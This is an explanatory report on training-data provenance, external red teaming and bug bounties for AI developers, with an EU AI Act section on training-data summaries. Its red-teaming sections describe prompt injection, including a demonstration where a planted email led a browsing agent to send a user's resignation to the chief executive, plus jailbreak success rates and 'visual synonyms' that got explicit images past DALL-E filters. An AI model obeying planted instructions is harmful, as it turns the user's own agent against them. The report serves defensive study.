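# Training-data provenance, external red teaming and bug bounties as safety practice for AI model developers

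## What these practices are and what they are meant to prevent

Companies that build AI models use training-data provenance, external red teaming and bug bounties to try to find and remove faults, ideally before anyone gets hurt. Provenance work means keeping a record of each dataset's source, date, licence and collection method, and of every filter or change applied since. An external red team is a group of outsiders whom the developer commissions to make a model fail, so that the developer's engineers can fix the fault. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay strangers who report faults that fall within published rules. Most of this comes from computer security and fits AI imperfectly, in ways that matter later in this report.

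### An invented case

Suppose a developer is two weeks from releasing an assistant that browses the web. When a user asks for a hotel in Porto, the assistant opens pages, compares prices, fills in forms and, with permission, searches the user's mailbox for a loyalty number. The underlying model first learned from a very large collection of text (pre-training), then went through later stages that shaped how it behaves (post-training). The person who approves the release needs to know what the model learned from, who has attacked it, and where outsiders can report problems they find after the release.

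A provenance record shows what data a model was trained on, which helps engineers investigate unexpected outputs. For example, if an assistant is asked about a private person and recites her home address, engineers can use the record to look for the source that contained the address, check which other models used it, and remove that source from the training data. Without a record, they have to guess where the address came from.

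The two main kinds of attack on such an assistant are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules, and the attacker is usually the user. A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of forbidden requests. In prompt injection, a third party targets the user by planting instructions in material the model reads, which divert the model from the user's task. TechInformed, summarising OpenAI's account, lists emails, documents, calendar invites, forums and webpages as possible carriers. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, is a real product of this type. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an internal demonstration in which an automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user wanted an out-of-office reply, but the agent found the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

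A developer needs at least a disclosure policy, meaning published rules for receiving reports from outsiders. A bug bounty is a disclosure policy that also pays for reports. A safe harbour adds a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within the rules.

The red team will probably give the release manager an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated conditions. If 4 of 400 injections work, the rate is 1%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that a rate that low "still represents meaningful risk", and it does because attackers can retry. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about 63% for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers build on attempts that nearly worked.

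The "stated conditions" also matter a great deal. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.8, in internal tests that combine attack techniques already known to work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the same model gave way in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan. The two rates differ by a factor of roughly seventy, yet both may be correct. The later Opus 5 gave way in 2.0% of cases on Gray Swan's test and in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, which they surely are not, zero out of 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence.

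### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

People in the field use these terms loosely. The table gives a working definition of each and applies it to one fault in the hotel-booking assistant.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour of a system that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has followed | The assistant treats text on a web page as though the user had typed it |
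| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can exploit | The same behaviour, since anyone who owns a web page can plant text on it |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident | That behaviour, plus access to the mailbox, plus permission to send mail without asking |
| Incident | A real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation | The assistant forwards a guest's booking codes to a thief, who cancels the stay and pockets the refund |

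Some flaws are not vulnerabilities. The standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers only weaknesses that affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. If the assistant gives worse hotel advice to people who write in Arabic, none of these is affected and no attacker is involved. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the broader term "flaw" for this reason, defining it as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the design. This definition presupposes that the developer wrote down the intent and scope. The table follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which defines a flaw as behaviour that lets somebody breach an explicit or implicit policy.

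The other terms are not used consistently either. Longpre and colleagues define "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way, and say that safety engineers use the first word and security people the second. In *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, a hazard is an event that could have led to harm, and an incident is one that did. If the assistant drafts the email to the thief, a confirmation box appears, and the user clicks "no", that is a hazard under the OECD's definition. Under *FLARE-AI*'s definition, it would be an incident if the draft alone broke a policy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a working definition that includes near misses like this one, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two registries using different definitions could monitor the same assistant for the same month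 and publish different totals, which makes it hard to tell whether incidents are going down.

### Where a fix can go

The developer can fix a flaw at several stages, and the stage determines how soon users get the fix and what the fix can affect.

The earliest stage at which developers can fix a problem is the training data, where they can delete a page that contains someone's home address, or every page from the same source. This does little against prompt injection, which no particular document causes. Deletion also has no effect until a model is trained on the cleaned data, and pre-training is so expensive that few developers would repeat it over one bad answer. Developers can also change how much weight each source gets during pre-training, with the same delay. Fixes at these two stages therefore mostly benefit the next model.

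Post-training is cheaper, and much of the work on prompt injection happens there. Anthropic shows its models simulated web pages containing injections and uses reinforcement learning to reward them for recognising the injections and refusing to comply. OpenAI has also automated the search for attacks. According to ITPro, an automated red team looks for new injections and the company trains updated agents against them in a loop, giving priority to attacks that currently work.

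A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones. The developer can add or adjust one without changing the main model. A classifier strict enough to catch every planted instruction will also block some ordinary hotel pages, which is a form of over-refusal.

Developers can also use product settings to make the assistant ask before it sends mail, or to keep it off certain sites. In August 2025 Anthropic said it had given its browser agent new standing instructions on sensitive data and blocked it from high-risk categories of sites, such as financial services and pirated content. With its safety mitigations in place, the success rate of attacks fell from 23.6% to 11.2%.

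The last measure is account monitoring. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that violations of some policies cannot be seen in any single answer, and that the company may enforce these policies through monitoring and action against accounts. This suits jailbreaks, where the account belongs to the person misbehaving, but helps less with prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim and closing it would harm them further.

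According to Cattell and colleagues, fixing a flaw in an AI model may mean retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and it is often hard to say when the model counts as repaired. Flaws in ordinary software seldom involve these choices. A programmer who finds a buffer overflow, for example, corrects the code.

### From a flaw to an incident that does not happen

All three practices are process measures, meaning that an outsider can judge whether and how a developer carried them out. The developer in the invented case could truthfully report that it documented every dataset, hired forty testers for six weeks and answered each bounty report within five days. An outcome measure counts the harm that followed, such as the number of guests who lost their bookings. An attack success rate falls between the two because it measures how the model behaves, but in a test with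 attacks that the testers chose.

The case for process measures rests on a causal chain. Someone finds a flaw and reports it to a person who can act on it. That person understands the flaw, and the developer fixes it. The fix still works when attackers change their approach, and it prevents an incident.

Sometimes it is easy to see the early steps, in which a flaw is found, reported, understood and fixed. Ahmad and colleagues recount how red teamers testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generators discovered that "visual synonyms" got sexually explicit pictures past the existing defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Their account does not establish how many explicit images this prevented.

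Each of these steps can fail. Testers may never think of hotel pages. An outsider who does may not know where to report the problem. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers were unaware of the existing reporting channels, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. A report can also reach one developer but not others whose products have a similar flaw. Brave, a browser company, disclosed a flaw in Comet, the AI browser of its competitor Perplexity, and Fortune (2025) reports that Brave's research found all AI-powered browsers vulnerable to this kind of attack.

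Everyone expects models to make mistakes, so a developer learns little from one bad output. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a repeatable recipe for getting past the filter is far more useful than a complaint that it missed one message. A developer can also dismiss a valid report by insisting that the system is performing within its normal error rate, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise.

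With prompt injection, the hardest part is probably making a fix last. OpenAI aims to find and patch exploits before anyone uses them in real attacks, but it concedes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". When a fix blocks one planted instruction, the attacker can write another. Test results also go out of date because the developer keeps changing the model after the red team has finished.

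A flaw gets a lasting fix only if it is found, reported, understood and fixed, and the fix then holds. If each of these five steps succeeded four times in five, independently, only about a third of flaws would end in a lasting fix (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are made up, but they show why improving one step may achieve little when another is weak. The three practices address different steps. A red team finds flaws and has a contractual duty to report them, a bounty gives outsiders a reason to report them, and a provenance record helps engineers understand where a behaviour came from.

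Unlike the earlier links, the final link can't be observed directly. The thief may never have tried the hotel trick, or may have found the assistant well defended and got the codes by sending the guest an ordinary phishing email instead. Software security has had about thirty years longer than AI to collect evidence on how often the whole chain holds in practice.

### Where the practices came from

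People have broken into computer systems to learn how to protect them since the 1960s, when several users could first share one computer at the same time. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) records that the RAND Corporation carried out early penetration studies of such machines for the US government. In 1972 an Air Force panel reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get round the security controls of existing systems. The panel concluded that patching the holes was difficult, expensive and probably futile, and that the Air Force should design security in from the start.

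Bug bounties began in the early years of the commercial web. In October 1995 Netscape offered $1,000 for a severe security bug in the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser, if nobody had found the bug before and Netscape could reproduce it. Lesser bugs earned a chance at a mug or a polo shirt. In *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a sarcastic mailing-list post, "Alice de 'nonymous" quoted the rules and complained that Netscape alone would decide which bugs were severe and did not promise to answer every question. People who run bounties still hear both complaints. According to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, bounties really took off only in 2004, when Mozilla began paying $500 for critical bugs.

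Dataset documentation arose separately, from worries about bias. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) drew up questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains and how its creators collected it. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists two other proposals from 2018. Datasheets made this kind of documentation popular, but Gebru and colleagues said they did not intend them for provenance or version tracking, so a full provenance record has to go further.

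In the summer of 2021, Twitter ran a one-week bounty challenge, open to anyone, to find bias in the algorithm that cropped pictures on its site. Tech Brew (2021) put the prize money at $7,000. The winning entry showed that the algorithm favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* concluded that the model had often learned such biases from its training data, a public collection of human eye movements that other developers could be using too. OpenAI began external red teaming the following year, with DALL-E 2.

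In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government, and the White House announced eight more signatories that September (White House, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) commits the companies to internal and external red teaming and to bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, though only for models more powerful than any then on the market. It uses "provenance" to mean marking AI-generated images and audio. None of the eight commitments requires a company to record what data it trained its models on.

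## Recording where training data came from

To trace something like the recited home address, an engineer needs a record that links pages to datasets and datasets to models. The data team has to store these links while building the dataset, because it can't recover some of them later.

### The steps, in order

The team begins with an inventory of every source it plans to use, including purchased files and datasets left over from the previous model. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read all the datasheet questions before they collect anything, while they can still change the plan. Skipping a site that forbids crawling takes much less work than removing its data from a finished corpus.

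For each source, the team records the origin, the date of copying, the supplier, the licence, and any sign that the owner permits or objects to the use. The licence can be hard to establish. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages with a Creative Commons marker. The search also caught pages where only a photograph had an open licence, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered all the content. They excluded some sources because of "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant.

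Data owners also state their objections in several different places. Many developers check robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers may fetch. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited a web-scraped collection of captioned images and found objections in image metadata, copyright notices and watermarks as well. The sets of restricted images found by each method of checking overlapped very little. The paper recommends storing the address of the page where each image appeared, since the image's own address does not lead to the notice printed beside it.

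Next, the team computes a cryptographic hash of each file. The hash is a short string, however large the file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. Anyone who has the file later can recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one to check that nothing has changed. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) suggests recording hashes or signatures at several points in the data supply chain, which also helps locate the stage at which a file changed.

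The team then logs every filter, merge and deduplication, with the software version, the settings and the number of documents removed. The log should also keep the addresses of discarded duplicates. Otherwise, if sites A and B carry the same text and the software keeps only site B's copy, deleting site A's data later will leave the text in the dataset.

Finally, the team links each dataset version to the training runs that used it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends keeping a training configuration detailed enough to reproduce the run, the test results that justified release, and any waivers for particular data sources. Software can do much of this. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites MLflow2PROV, a tool that extracts such histories from common machine-learning software with little extra work for engineers.

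### A complete record for one web source

The record below is for an invented travel forum. It covers the ten dataset fields in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), voluntary guidelines that seven national cybersecurity agencies published with the European Commission. It also covers consent signals, training runs, approval and later events, which have no separate fields in the G7's dataset list.

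| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Douro Travellers' Forum, version 3 (replaces version 2, from 2024) |
| Identifier | web-forum-0192-v3 |
| Intended use | Pre-training |
| Content | Public threads about travel in northern Portugal; plain text, English and Portuguese |
| Origin | Forum members wrote the posts; the developer's crawler copied them from the public site. Each document keeps its page address |
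| Supplier | None |
| Collection dates | 3–9 March 2026 |
| Licence | Creative Commons BY-SA 4.0 for members' posts, according to the site's terms (copy saved 3 March). Does not cover photographs or quoted newspaper articles |
| Consent signals | robots.txt allowed the crawler on 3 March (copy saved). No objection to AI training in the terms, page headers or copyright notice |
| Sensitivity | User names; some phone numbers and home addresses; copyrighted text |
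| Raw files | 37 files in restricted storage, with a signed list of their hashes |
| Changes, in order | 412,000 pages fetched; dropped 9,000 without text, 21,000 in other languages, 14,000 with phone numbers or street addresses, and 118,000 near-duplicates (addresses kept). 250,000 remain |
| Software | Crawler 5.1; text extractor 2.8; language filter 1.4; personal-data filter 3.0; deduplicator 4.2 |
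| Size | 180 million tokens (words or parts of words); mean of 720 per document |
| Hash of final file | SHA-256, beginning 7c1e9a40 |
| Merged into | Web Mix 12, on 2 April 2026 |
| Training runs | Pre-training run 0417, from 20 April 2026; software confirmed the hash of Web Mix 12 at the start |
| Approval | Head of data, 12 March 2026; no waivers |
| Later events | 2 June 2026: new site terms forbid AI training. No further crawls; legal review of version 3 still open |

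Without the saved copies from March, the developer would struggle to show that the forum had allowed the crawl. If the assistant outputs an address from one of the 250,000 remaining pages, the engineer knows that version 3.0 of the personal-data filter missed it, and can check what that version missed in other sources.

### Datasheets and machine-readable formats

A datasheet records some of the same information in prose. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), it has over fifty questions, covering the dataset from motivation to maintenance. The questions cover who funded the work, how much the collectors earned, whether the people in the data knew about it, and whether they could withdraw their consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the answers because they wanted creators to stop and think. Data cards, proposed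 in 2022, serve a similar purpose, as documentation for teams. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that developers should require a datasheet before admitting any training dataset to their registry.

Datasheets take time to write. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* provided full ones for only three popular datasets and used a much shorter "data brief" for its wider survey, because the full format did not scale. A developer that trains on hundreds of datasets would need hundreds of datasheets, as well as people to read them.

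Machine-readable formats make large numbers of records searchable. They extend the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. SPDX, one of the two main formats, gained AI and dataset profiles with version 3.0 in April 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the dataset profile's fields for origin, suppliers, collection process, preprocessing, intended use, known biases and sensitive data. The other main format is CycloneDX, whose AI version is called ML-BOM. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines the current CycloneDX specification, version 1.7. In an example from CycloneDX's *ai models and model cards*, the entry for a speech model points to its training dataset as a separate component. With such pointers, a program can list every model that used the forum.

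*TAIBOM* (2025) argues that CycloneDX cannot express how datasets relate to each other or what role each plays in training. It also says SPDX lacks provenance tracking, which seems inconsistent with the fields in the SPDX 3.0 dataset profile. *TAIBOM* proposes signed manifests that list each file's hash, source address, access time and licence, and link to the training configuration and the trained system. A reader can use the signature to check who signed the manifest and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the information in it, such as the licence, was correct when it was signed.

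Few developers can generate these files automatically. More than two years after SPDX 3.0 came out, Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) wrote in *AIGen* that practical tools for generating them were still scarce. They built one that collects the information automatically. Automation works well for hashes and dates, but a person still has to read the forum's terms.

### How accurate existing records are

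The best evidence on the quality of dataset records comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets, all for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. The annotators gathered licence information from three sites where people share code and datasets, then searched the datasets' papers and repositories for the licence the creators had given the data itself.

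| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed (of 1,858 datasets) | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing more permissive than the annotators' finding | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use (of 432) | 58 | 122 | 7 |
| Restricted datasets with no licence listed (of 432) | 374 | 217 | 256 |

The annotators found licences for all but about 31% of the datasets, so most of the missing information existed somewhere. The percentages in the second row match the audit's counts only if a blank entry is treated as more permissive than a non-commercial licence, so many of these "wrong" licences are missing ones. The last two rows separate wrong licences from missing ones for the 432 datasets that the annotators classed as non-commercial or academic-only. Hugging Face listed 28% of these as open to commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think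 that contributors often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data. They also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, which they acknowledge is disputed for people who did not generate the data themselves.

The Initiative's next audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), compared the licences of 3,916 datasets with the terms of the sites and models that supplied their content. Datasets that had a permissive licence or no licence, but drew on a source with restrictions, accounted for 79% of text tokens, 55% of speech hours and 65% of video hours. These figures probably overstate how much material is restricted, since a restriction on one source can count against a whole dataset.

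Licences and site terms can also conflict. Longpre and colleagues point out that YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even for videos whose owners chose an open licence. The Common Pile includes transcripts of 1.1 million such videos. The licence and the platform's terms need separate entries in a provenance record, because a single "permission" field would hide the conflict.

Members of the Initiative have since studied which models people download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and had annotators examine 2,875 of the most popular models in detail. Models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. This share could fall without any developer becoming more secretive, because less open models could become more popular.

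### Data that is hard to document

When a developer trains on user conversations, consent comes from individual users, who may change their minds. The developer should record the wording that users saw, their account setting at the time, and a coded identifier for finding and deleting one person's conversations. The identifier is a privacy risk, so it should be stored separately. If a user withdraws consent, the developer can leave her conversations out of the next dataset version, but existing models have already been trained on them. Users also paste in other people's emails, and a user's account setting does not give consent on those people's behalf.

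When a developer buys data from a vendor, it may see only a contract and the delivered files. It should hash the files when they arrive and record the vendor's sources, its collection methods and the rights it promised. A warranty may help the developer recover money if the vendor granted a licence it had no right to grant, but it won't help an engineer trace a home address in the data to the page it came from. If the vendor won't name its sources, the developer should record them as "unknown" so that the person approving the dataset can see that this information is missing.

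**Text generated by other models.** The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for the methods used to create synthetic data. In practice, these include the exact model version, the prompts, any documents given to the model, and the terms of use on that date. Existing records often omit even the model version. In the 2024 audit, the most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15.0% of synthetic datasets. ChatGPT has run on many different models, so such an entry doesn't identify which one wrote the text. Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-generated text because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

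**Datasets assembled from other datasets.** The Flan Collection, one of those in the 2023 audit, contains 450 datasets. A licence on such a collection may not cover its contents. Several large web corpora, for example, use the ODC-By licence, which applies to the collection and leaves the copyright in each document with its author. A cautious developer could apply the strictest licence in a collection to everything in it, but would lose a lot of usable data. It is safer to keep a separate record for each component and point to it. Mahari and colleagues designed their "Data Provenance Cards" for this purpose. Software generates the cards, and a developer who merges two collections can join the files.

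### From an output back to a document

A provenance record shows which documents went into a model, but tracing an output to a document requires searching the training text. Outsiders can do that only if the developer publishes the text, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that finds passages of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in several trillion tokens of training data, quickly enough for a user to wait for the result.

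The search relies on a suffix array, an index of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range to search, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Searching four trillion positions takes about 42 halvings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) works through an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The program splits the answer into tokens and, from each token that starts a word, looks for the longest sequence that occurs in the corpus. It then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. The remaining matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The program retrieves the documents that contain these matches and ranks them by relevance.

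This kind of matching would work well for a recited home address, which has to be almost exact to do any harm. It works less well when the model has reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point ranking measure for snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. It found few matches, mostly in the reasoning around the judgement rather than in the judgement itself.

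Even a perfect match between a model's output and a training document shows only that the text was in the training data. The same phrase may occur on a thousand pages, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. Working out which documents influenced an answer is still a research problem.

Other open projects could support the same kind of search. Kandpal and colleagues published the filtered text and code behind their two Comma models, and the Swiss developers of Apertus also trained on openly available data. Closed developers publish less. OpenAI cited competition and safety in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) when it withheld details of how it had built the dataset. Mahari and colleagues blame the lack of disclosure on the effort of attributing so many sources and on growing scrutiny over copyright. The legal worry has some basis, since copyright complaints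 have led to takedowns of the Pile, a well-known public training dataset. Some laws now require a public summary of the training data anyway. A closed developer that withholds the text can still keep full records and run the same search internally when someone complains about an address.

### How a record fails

If the team had waited until September, six months after the crawl, to document the travel forum, the site's terms would by then have forbidden AI training, and nobody would have saved the March version or remembered the filter settings. Reconstruction is slow and incomplete. The Initiative's volunteers went through about 500 papers by hand to find out where the text in their datasets came from. A language model can help fill the gaps, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns that it may invent an answer. Once a guess is in the record it looks like any other entry, so the team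 should label it.

The team might instead have downloaded a ready-made copy of the forum from a hosting site and copied the licence shown there. The uploader may have chosen that licence for his crawling script. The 2023 audit used a good rule to guard against this mistake. Its annotators accepted a licence only if they could attribute it to the dataset's creators and it applied to the data itself, not just to any code.

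A record can also become wrong when a run restarts with different data. Suppose run 0417 crashes in May and an engineer restarts it with Web Mix 11, which contains the 2024 version of the forum, with home addresses still in it. The record would still indicate that the model never trained on those addresses, so an engineer investigating a leak would rule out the forum and might spend days looking elsewhere. To prevent this, the training software should check the dataset's hash at the start and at every restart, and stop if it doesn't match the recorded one.

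## What developers publish about their training data

Someone who finds her home address in a chatbot's answer can read only what the developer publishes about its training data. Until 2026, developers published very little about the largest commercial models. European Union law now requires a public summary of the training data, and most large developers have begun to publish one for at least some of their models.

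### The European duty and its dates

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The requirement also covers open-source models, which the Act exempts from some other paperwork. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

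Since 2 August 2025, a provider must publish the summary by the day it puts a new model on the EU market. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and they may leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify each gap. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so for the first year it could not fine providers that did not comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

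A provider that trains a model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

### The template, field by field

The template covers every stage of training. It leaves out material that a model processes while in use, such as the hotel pages a browsing assistant opens, unless the model learns from it.

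| Field | What the provider must publish | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name and contact details; a representative in the EU if the provider is based elsewhere | |
| 1.2 Model | Exact version names; any model it derives from, with a link to that summary; date of release in the EU | |
| 1.3 Overall data | Size of each type of data in one of three bands (for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more); kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Exact size; the mix of sources |
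| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| 2.2.1 Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video | Names of licensors; terms; content |
| 2.2.2 Other private datasets | Names, if already public; otherwise a general description | Names of datasets not publicly known |
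| 2.3 Scraped data | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; months of collection; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains; individual pages and works |
| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and which products | Amounts; how it selected the data |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Names of the marketed models that generated it; some information about unreleased ones | Prompts and methods |
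| 2.6 Other sources | A description in prose, for example of digitised books or human ratings | Details |
| 3.1 Copyright opt-outs | Which opt-out signals the provider respects, and how | |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how it avoids or removes such content | Details of the filters |

The Commission requires providers to disclose little about licensed data, because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know that their work is being used. Providers must disclose more about public datasets because they can hardly claim that the names of these datasets are secret.

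A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or video, that the provider used. If a provider trains on 5 trillion tokens of public text, it can leave any dataset under 150 billion tokens unnamed. At most 33 datasets of one type can exceed the threshold, and a provider that used a hundred datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them. The notice forbids splitting a dataset to get under the limit.

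Suppose a developer scraped text from 400,000 domains. The developer must name in its summary the 40,000 that supplied the most text. The invented travel forum, with 180 million tokens, would almost certainly be among them. A small personal site with somebody's address on it would probably be among the other 360,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. Small and medium-sized companies have to name only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up with the same crawl would name 1,000.

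### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office used its new powers within the month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably a mistake, since Euractiv reported on the requests on the 26th.

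If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. The Commission can later evaluate the model, order corrective measures and restrict the model's availability in the EU. By early December there was no sign that the Office had gone this far over a missing or thin summary. The further questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November concerned safety incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up its information requests with the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market.

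People whose work or personal data went into a model have no easy way to start this process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on a model have their own channel, and insiders can report anonymously. A novelist who can't find a summary can use neither channel, though she can still sue under copyright law.

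The European Commission may strengthen the rules. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists the options in a consultation that ran until 3 November. The options include record-keeping duties, independent audits, and a rebuttable presumption that a developer used a rightsholder's content. The Commission has not said which options it prefers.

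### How the published summaries score

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. Each summary gets two grades, from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether readers can obtain the document, understand it and act on it, for example by making a copyright claim.

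The graders turned the template into 242 questions, 46 of them on scraped data. They score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, give important questions more weight, average the results within each section and then across sections, and convert the final average to a letter grade. One person scores the summary, then reviews the scores with a second person. This catches mistakes but does not show whether two people working separately would agree.

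In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and one similar document. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and gave grades for 64 of them. These are some examples:

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
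| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Adobe | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

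Seven of the 64 summaries, all from small developers, earned an A+ for usefulness. Twenty-seven got a D+ or worse, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The Lab also lists 46 models, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. It calls this analysis preliminary and says that finding summaries has been the hardest part, so some of the missing summaries may exist. Providers put them in model repositories, on legal pages or in PDFs under various titles. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest in *Recommendations* (2026) that the AI Office host all the summaries on one site.

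The graders treat the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward extra detail, so a provider can meet the legal minimum and still lose points. The grades therefore do not measure legal compliance. The graders also skip questions that do not apply, which makes a good grade easier for some providers. Bria AI says it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Its summary earned a B+ and an A+ with almost no information about what the data contains.

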